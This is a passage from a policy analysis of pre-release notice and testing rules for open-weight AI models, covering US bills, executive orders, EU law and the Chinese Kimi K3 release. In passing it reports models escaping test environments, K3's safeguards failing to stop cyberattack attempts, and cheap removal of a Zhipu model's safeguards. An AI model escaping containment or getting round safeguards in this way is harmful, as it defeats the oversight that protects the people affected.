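The White House has not given a detailed public explanation of the exemption, but the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie thought the likely aim was to keep the United States competitive with China. According to 凤凰网, Trump has argued that formal regulation would only help China overtake American companies. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a business that cannot get a good American one may build on a Chinese one instead.

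Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs while small developers and research groups cannot. He also says open weights help defenders, and points out that the summer's escapes from test environments involved closed models.

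Oktenli argues that a government test of the original model could be out of date within days, because people produce thousands of variants after publication. Users might still take the test as official approval. He would rather test the systems people actually run, with their tools and permissions, and encourage open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat.

The variants make certification difficult, but they strengthen the case for a warning. Nobody can review thousands of modified copies, so the original release is the only point at which talking to one developer covers all of them. Testing the original also provides a minimum estimate of what the variants can do. If the original can already break into a hospital's network, versions later trained for hacking will probably be at least as good at it.

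The argument about costs is stronger against mandatory testing than against notice, because thirty days of review could seriously hurt a small company, while an email with a release date would not. Capability triggers the order's review, so a small developer would face it only if it had built a model as dangerous as those of the largest companies.

### The case against it

The order exempts open models from review, even though a developer cannot take them back once they are released. If that were the only consideration, it would make more sense to review open models and exempt closed ones, but closed models are currently more capable. MacCarthy has also argued that the government's review should apply to open-weight models.

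Nolan adds that the exemption seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies. A voluntary American review might not have reached them anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for such models because it depends on cooperation before release. Hoefer's point is a good reason to expect little from the framework abroad, but it does not explain why American open-weight developers should be exempt.

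Competition with China does not clearly favour the exemption either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a boost. According to 凤凰网's account of the WIRED report, some administration officials worried that if only closed models could earn a form of official approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to make them. The same officials acknowledged that a test lasting up to 30 days could also slow development.

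The exemption also removes the pressure that makes the voluntary system work. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval system within weeks of its signing, citing the June directive to Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Closed developers therefore have strong reasons to tell the government about a new model, while exempt open-weight developers have no comparable reason. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

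In July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The framework created the second of these gaps by limiting covered models to closed ones.

### Secrecy and the largest companies

A White House official defended not publishing the framework, telling Axios that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Others cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to Mitchell. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

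In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of conversations previewing the framework.

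This complaint is convincing about unequal access to information. A company that attended the August meeting can plan its releases around the review, while a competitor that did not has to rely on news reports. The effect on the market is less certain. The review delays the large companies' products but not those of open-weight developers, which could help the smaller firms catch up. The large companies gain overall only if customers come to treat a reviewed model as safer, and it is too early to know whether they will.

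Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, but had blacked out nearly everything of substance (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

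On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's August defence that unclassified material need not be public either. Unless the court orders its release, an open-weight developer that was not at the August meeting will have no official text from which to learn whether the government would accept its model for review, or whom to call.

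## Bills in Congress and proposals for longer waits

Executive Order 14409 did not require developers to tell the government anything before a release, and its implementing framework excludes open models even from the voluntary 30-day review. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require federal testing before release. Members of both parties have proposed mandatory rules, but none had become law by early December. Only one of the main bills sets a number of days, and none clearly requires developers to disclose plans to publish a model's weights.

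The idea of mandatory testing predates the order. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, including Angus King and Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill, whose official title begins *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put that office in the Commerce Department. According to the advocacy group ARI, the office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment. ARI's president, Brad Carson, hoped the bill would be a starting point for the next Congress. The bill lapsed when that session of Congress ended in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. Later bills kept the testing but assigned it to other agencies.

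### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would apply California's approach nationally. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded Trahan to join him.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a report that frontier developers would have to publish "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. As under SB 53, which uses the same words, developers could publish the report at release and give no advance warning. The summary lists the release date, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments as required contents, but not whether the weights will be open.

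The draft would do much more to shorten the government's response time. It would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. The government would then have staff who could evaluate a dangerous model quickly, but it would have no right to see the model before the public does.

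CAISI might still hear of a release through the auditors it licenses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor, give it sufficient access to company materials and let it report its audits to CAISI. An auditor who saw an unreleased model would already be in contact with the federal body best able to test it. As in Illinois, though, the audits check compliance, and planning to publish weights does not violate any rule.

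The draft also lets federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions against violations. If a company had promised in its safety framework not to publish the weights of models above some capability level, and an attorney general learned beforehand that it planned to do so, a court could in principle stop the release.

Obernolte has since written a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text is dated July 22. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI.

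### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill on September 29, 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme, and would ban anyone from deploying such a system without taking part. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, which over a year would equal 73% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million.

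The bill explicitly covers open-weight releases, since its definition of "deploy" extends to any release outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". This definition handles staged releases better than SB 53 does. If a company first offered a model through its own servers and published the weights six months later, publishing the weights would be a second deployment, and the company would have to be in compliance on that day too.

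The bill is less clear about when the department would learn of the plan. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, so its duty to participate begins very early. But the bill sets no deadline for registering and doesn't specify how many days must pass between testing and release. Developers must hand over code, training data and weights "on request", so officials would need to know about a model before they could request its weights.

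The ban on deployment is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, a developer that joins the programme and answers requests may publish its weights even if the tests go badly, because the bill does not make release depend on the results. On a broader reading, a developer has not participated until the department finishes testing, and the department could delay a release indefinitely because the bill sets no time limit. The narrow reading fits the text better, but a company facing a fine of at least $1 million a day might well wait for the department's permission anyway.

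Under the Senate bill, anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system also counts as a developer, but the bill does not define "substantially". A small firm that downloaded a very large open-weight model and retrained it could therefore have to join the programme before sharing its version. The EU avoids most such cases by setting its threshold for modifications at a third of the original training compute.

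The 10^26 threshold, like California's, would miss many capable models. The energy secretary could lower it only if Congress enacted a resolution approving the new definition. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day.

### Warner's 21 days

Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* that it would require government testing of the most advanced models. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce.

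The duty depends on a model's capability rather than on compute. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that a model is covered if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A new board based at NIST would write the tests. The words "could be modified" suit open-weight models well, as did similar words in Biden's order.

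Notification duties triggered by a model's capabilities usually take effect late, but Warner's bill avoids this by counting its deadline back from the release. A developer that discovered on the planned launch day that its model was covered would have to send the weights to the NSA and wait three weeks before releasing it.

The NSA would also get everything it needed to run the model, including configuration files and software libraries. It could remove the safeguards and test the model as an attacker would use it. Handing over weights is a serious security concern for a company that plans to keep them secret, but much less of one for a company about to post them online.

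With three weeks' notice, an agency that needed 25 days to respond, as in the earlier examples, would still be four days late (a margin of 21 − 25 = −4 days). King & Spalding notes that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, so a developer that delivered the weights on time could publish on the 21st day whatever the NSA had found. Officials could warn banks and utilities by then, but they would need another law to stop the release.

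A developer that fails to comply faces fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available afterward, which adds up to at least $36.5 million over a year. The developer of a hosted model can end the fines by taking the model offline. If downloaded copies of an open-weight model count as the model being available, the fines might never stop. That would be a strong deterrent, though a court might find the fines excessive.

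| Proposal | Trigger | Who receives information | Days before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | New frontier model | The public | 0 | Injunction for a violation |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | None set | Ban on deployment by developers that do not participate |
| Warner | Dangerous capability | NSA | 21 | None beyond daily fines |

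Warner's bill comes closest to a notification duty for open-weight releases. If a developer first releases a model by publishing its weights, the NSA gets 21 days' warning. But the bill does not appear to require the developer to say that the weights will be open, or to give a second notice if it hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. The gap matters less here than in the EU, because the NSA would already have had months to test the actual weights and would lack only the publication date.

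The Hawley-Blumenthal bill regulates the act of publishing weights but does not require notice of the decision to publish them. Under the Great American AI Act, the public would learn that a model exists no later than the day of its release.

Two newer efforts are less specific. The Senate negotiators' September draft, which would let the government block unsafe models, also includes a duty of care for AI companies, Stan reports. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

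### Amodei's outline and the 60-to-90-day wait

On November 30, 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies need to slow down. He would require:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally;
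- testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build later ones;
- limits on the pace of frontier development.

The government could use a defined administrative process to block both the training and the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh, an investor who now writes a newsletter, calls the combination "something close to a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). According to Parekh, companies would share the sensitive details of their assessments with independent evaluators or regulators. If regulators received them when training began, the assessments would serve as early notices, much like those the EU requires.

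The wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, is meant to prevent AI models from building their own successors faster than people can supervise. It does not apply to public release. If a company finishes a model on March 1 and the wait is 90 days, the company may not use the model to improve its next one until May 30, but it may sell access to the model or publish the weights on March 2 if the model has passed its other tests.

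Open weights would make such a wait very hard to enforce, because competitors could use the model in their own research the day the weights were published. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's wording that the model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models, which does not specify by whom. A rule that bound only the developer would leave everyone else free to use the published weights, while one that bound everyone would require officials to police thousands of private copies, many of them abroad. Lawmakers could solve this by delaying publication of the weights until the wait ended, though Amodei has not proposed that. An agency with a 25-day response time would then have 35 to 65 days to spare, more than under any of the bills, provided it learned of the model when the wait began.

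Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a longer wait. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

The testing and blocking powers bear more directly on open-weight releases. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Forkast reports that he wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Under that policy, a developer could not publish the weights of a dangerous model without the government seeing it first. His November outline is looser because it refers to blocking "commercial model releases".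 A company that gave its weights away might argue that its release was not commercial, so a statute would need to cover free releases explicitly, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that small competitors cannot, so a rule that appears to restrain large companies may protect them from competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion.

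Sacks had been making related arguments since September. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

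A post archived by The Code, apparently written by Amodei, responds to the accusation of regulatory capture. It points out that SB 53's most extensive requirements start at $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic has argued for tougher tests on frontier models than on less advanced ones. The post argues that slowing only the best models would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, "including open-weights".

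This is a good defence of the waiting period, which would hurt Anthropic more than a company still catching up. It also partly answers Sacks's question about permission, because a company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. The defence is weaker for mandatory testing without a revenue threshold, because both Senate bills would apply to a small developer with a sufficiently large or capable model, and that developer would have to take on costs that Anthropic already pays.

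Open-weight developers also object more broadly. In July, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter against federal restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios. Forkast argues that Amodei's position replaces a ban with compliance costs so high that they favour established companies. Warner's test could add to this worry, because almost any strong open model "could be modified" to do something dangerous, and a developer would not know whether its model was covered until the board had written its evaluations.

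These are serious objections to long reviews and to a power to block releases, but they are much weaker against a short notice period, as are the arguments for the White House exemption. None of the proposals would impose a notice duty alone on open-weight developers.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to have a better chance of passing a law, though the White House may respond coolly. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Separately, in September members advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese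 ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

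## Kimi K3 and whether the duties reach foreign developers

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the White House was still finishing its framework for American closed models. The only known warning was the company's public announcement 11 days earlier, and no government appears to have received a notice. Some existing rules formally apply to a company like Moonshot, but they are much harder to enforce when the company has no office or money in the jurisdiction.

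### From announcement to download

Because of the time difference, accounts give both July 16 and July 17 as the day Moonshot unveiled K3. Gordon (2026) reported the launch in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* at 9:10 p.m. on July 16 in New York, when it was the morning of July 17 in Beijing.

At first, customers could use K3 only on Moonshot's servers. The company promised to publish the weights by July 27, and it had a commercial reason to do so. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand used up Moonshot's computing capacity so quickly that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own hardware and help spread it.

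The release plan was public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, showed a countdown to July 27 and let people sign up for an email when the weights appeared. With just under two days left, 230 users were waiting for the weights.

Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published the weights on the promised day, along with tools for running the model efficiently. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release that seven providers were already selling access to it through the OpenRouter marketplace.

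The 11 days were useful to government testers because they could already use K3 on Moonshot's servers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI in testing it, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the weights. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. The best American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June, averaged 11. K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 tries. The agencies also tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did in about 20 cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

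These results were reassuring about how K3 compared with the best closed models, but they also meant that attackers would soon be able to download a model better at hacking than any earlier open-weight one. The testing was partial because Moonshot's hosting setup limited which evaluations the agencies could run. AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public.

No law required Moonshot to offer a hosted version first. Moonshot released an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on November 6, 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month, apparently after anyone could download it.

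### What Washington considered

American officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models well before K3. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against these models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The department also considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a licence to supply. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these efforts.

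In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

K3 revived the debate within days. By July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions against Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had defended open models in general but called large-scale covert distillation of American models unacceptable. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through such distillation. On July 23, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White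 House official had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

The president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how strongly to act against the makers of Chinese open models. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those developers, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive instead. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

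None of these measures would have kept K3 off the internet, because Moonshot could have uploaded the files from Beijing whatever list it was on. The measures would mainly have hurt Moonshot's business with American companies. Officials had far more power over Anthropic in June, when a single Commerce Department directive led to two of its models going offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

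### Moonshot and the American state laws

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when Moonshot released K3. If K3 took more than 10^26 operations to train, Moonshot was a frontier developer under California's definition, which does not depend on where a company is based. It would then have had to publish a transparency report by July 16, when it began offering K3 to the public.

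Moonshot could object that California courts presume a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature intended it to. The attorney general would have a good reply, because SB 53 regulates making a model available to people, and people in California could use K3.

A California court would also need power over the company itself. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state court can generally hear such a case only if the company deliberately directed business at the state and the case relates to that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an online company can aim its conduct at California without treating the state differently from others.

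Posting free weights for anyone to download is a weaker link to California. The San Francisco company Anysphere based a product for its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, according to PBS, but a company can download weights without dealing with their developer. K3's licence creates a closer connection. Willison reports that a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. A large American company hosting K3 would therefore have to negotiate with Moonshot.

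Even if the court could hear the case, Moonshot was probably too small to fine. The $500 million threshold uses the previous year's revenue, so K3's 2026 sales could not have counted in July. Moonshot does not appear to have published its 2025 revenue, which was probably well below the threshold. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company. Moonshot therefore most likely owed California a report but faced no fine for failing to publish one. Alibaba, which also publishes weights, is far above the threshold.

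If a court fined Alibaba $1 million for ignoring SB 53, a Chinese court would be very unlikely to help California collect the money, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines. The state would have to seize the company's property in the United States, or money that American companies owed it, such as licence fees from companies that host its models. Alibaba does enough business abroad for this to be a real threat. But the state would have nothing to seize from a developer that gave its model away on unrestricted terms and had no American business.

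New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. From January 2027, a large foreign developer that deploys a frontier model in New York will have to file a disclosure statement there. The state may have an extra argument for jurisdiction over developers that upload weights to Hugging Face, because the company has its headquarters in New York City. A court might well decide that a free account is too weak a connection. Illinois copied the same definitions, so a company of Moonshot's probable size would not have to give the state internal-use summaries or undergo an audit.

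### Federal rules and the voluntary framework

Moonshot would have had nothing to file under the quarterly rule proposed under Executive Order 14110. The related proposal on cloud customers would have revealed its training run only if it rented American computers. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips and servers rather than require reporting, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rules like these may slow a foreign developer down, but they also encourage it to train on Chinese hardware, where no American cloud company would see the work.

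Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so jurisdiction hardly matters. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that American companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." Even if Moonshot had wanted to take part, it would have had no clear way to submit an open model.

The Warner and Hawley-Blumenthal bills would reach further, because neither is limited to American developers. If K3 had met the capability test in Warner's bill, Moonshot would have had to give the NSA the model's weights by June 25, which was 21 days before the hosted launch and 32 days before it published them.

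Federal courts may also have broader power over foreign companies than state courts do. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which applies to federal law, does not limit jurisdiction in the same way as the Fourteenth. Congress could therefore write a statute that reached companies with few ties to any one state. But Congress still could not make a company in Beijing give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the Chinese government might punish a company that did.

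### The EU's market-based rule

The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to cover Moonshot. It applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Moonshot sells access to K3 and negotiates licences with large hosts, so it would struggle to argue that publishing the weights was not a commercial activity. If training K3 took more than 10^25 operations, Moonshot's notice was probably due well before July. The Commission does not appear to have said whether it received one.

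A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market there. The representative's job is to check that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. K3 does not qualify for the open-source exemption from appointing a representative, because its licence requires large hosts to seek a separate agreement.

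The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the fine for a missing notice falls on the developer, and the Commission would have much the same trouble collecting it as California would. China's Data Security Law could also hinder requests for documents, because it forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or enforcement agencies without official approval.

Italy has already had a similar dispute with DeepSeek. In January 2025 its data protection authority asked DeepSeek how the company's chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face.

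A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear and unequivocal exclusion moves the duties to any company that builds the model into a product and places that product on the EU market. The Commission would then get its notice from a European business that had already downloaded the weights.

### Foreign developers with offices and customers

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, is also a foreign company, but it has American customers and an office in California. A California court would have little difficulty hearing a case against it, and the state could more easily find money to collect.

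| Rule | Moonshot | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports proposed under Executive Order 14110 | Not covered | French parent not covered; an American subsidiary would be |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered if K3 passes 10^26, but probably too small to fine; little property to seize | Covered above 10^26; local business makes a fine collectable if revenue is high enough |
| EU AI Act | Covered above 10^25; fine hard to collect | Covered above 10^25; fine easy to collect at home |
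| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, with open models excluded | Voluntary, with open models excluded; American customers give it more reason to cooperate on closed models |

Moonshot also has something to lose, because it needs other companies' hardware to spread its model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes using this dependence. The government would test all models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and could make access to the American market conditional on passing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026), in the same journal, also rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

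A condition on market access could work where a fine would not, because the government would enforce it against American hosts. A developer that wanted those hosts ready on release day would have to submit its model beforehand. Moonshot might have accepted a test in exchange for legal access to American data centres. People could still have downloaded the weights and run them on private machines, but officials would have known that the model was coming.

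A simpler approach would be to require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to tell the government about planned uploads of very large models, without anyone having to sue a company in China. Hugging Face is an American company, and it displayed K3's release date on its website. No government appears to have proposed such a rule. A developer could avoid it by uploading without warning or by using a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

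### What Chinese regulators learn

China has had filing rules for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which includes most general chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The general rules on algorithms give providers 10 working days after a service starts to file, but in practice companies complete the review of a generative model before its public launch, so the process works much like a licence. Much of the testing checks whether the model avoids politically forbidden content.

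The filing requirement applies to services rather than models. The measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, and define a provider as someone who supplies a service, including through a programming interface. Uploading weights to an American website does not clearly fit that definition. Moonshot meets it by offering the Kimi app, so Chinese regulators may well have known something about K3 before July 17. But the filing rules do not clearly require a company to say that it will publish the weights.

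The filings go to the CAC's provincial and national offices. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the process, but the lists come out too late to warn anyone and do not include planned dates for publishing weights. China does not appear to share the filings with foreign governments before a release.

Beijing may come to want more control over weights. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If China began requiring approval before its companies published weights abroad, its officials would get the advance notice that Washington lacks. Washington would benefit only indirectly, by having fewer releases to worry about.

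### The joint House report

In April 2026 two House committees began investigating the risks of Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Moonshot among the developers that concerned the committees. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees' report came out on November 20.

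American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China explain that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from. This makes it harder to give companies advance warning of a flaw in a model, because officials may not know which companies run it. Warnings about the model's hacking abilities are easier, since they can go to every hospital and bank, whether or not it uses the model.

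The committees also describe how quickly models with dangerous abilities are becoming available to download. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the report, users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

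Zhipu was already on the Entity List. Being listed can make it harder for a company to buy American chips, but evidently does not stop it from publishing a capable model.

The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley, they include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where companies get their models, an "AI bill of materials" recording which models a product contains, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They do not appear to recommend any way to learn of a Chinese release in advance. Systematic evaluation comes closest, but it would help before the weights were published only if the developer offered a hosted version first, as Moonshot did with K3.

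The administration is also considering requiring American companies that use Chinese AI to disclose it publicly, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage companies from relying on the models while avoiding restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a measure that could provide some warning. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of the proposal, says the Commerce Department should publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. If the 72 hours had started with K3's hosted launch on July 16, the assessment would have been due on July 19, eight days before the weights came out. The actual assessment took a week. If a developer publishes the weights on the first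 day, a 72-hour assessment would come too late to help anyone prepare.

### Whether the duties burden only domestic developers

K3 is a good example for opponents of notification duties. An American developer would have to file, while a Chinese competitor could ignore the same law and publish when it liked. The law would also miss important releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models." The open-weight model best at cyberattacks was Chinese in June 2026, and so was its successor in September.

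But American developers still publish capable open-weight models. OpenAI and Google both have families of them, and the startup Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, a day before Moonshot unveiled K3, as Krywko notes. A domestic duty could cover these companies and Meta, as well as foreign ones with enough business in the United States to make compliance worthwhile.

Notices about American closed models would also give governments time to get software flaws fixed before a foreign open-weight model catches up. Governments might have about five months, based on the House report's comparison of Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview.

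How unfair the burden is depends on what the duty requires. A 30-day wait or a licence could put an American open-weight developer at a real disadvantage to Moonshot, but having to give notice of only the release date would not, since Moonshot publicly announced its own date because the publicity was good for business. The case for requiring at least that much from domestic developers is strong, even though many of the most capable open-weight models would remain outside the duty. For those models, officials will mostly have to watch for voluntary announcements like K3's, which developers can stop making at any time.

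## Which open-weight releases would trigger a notice

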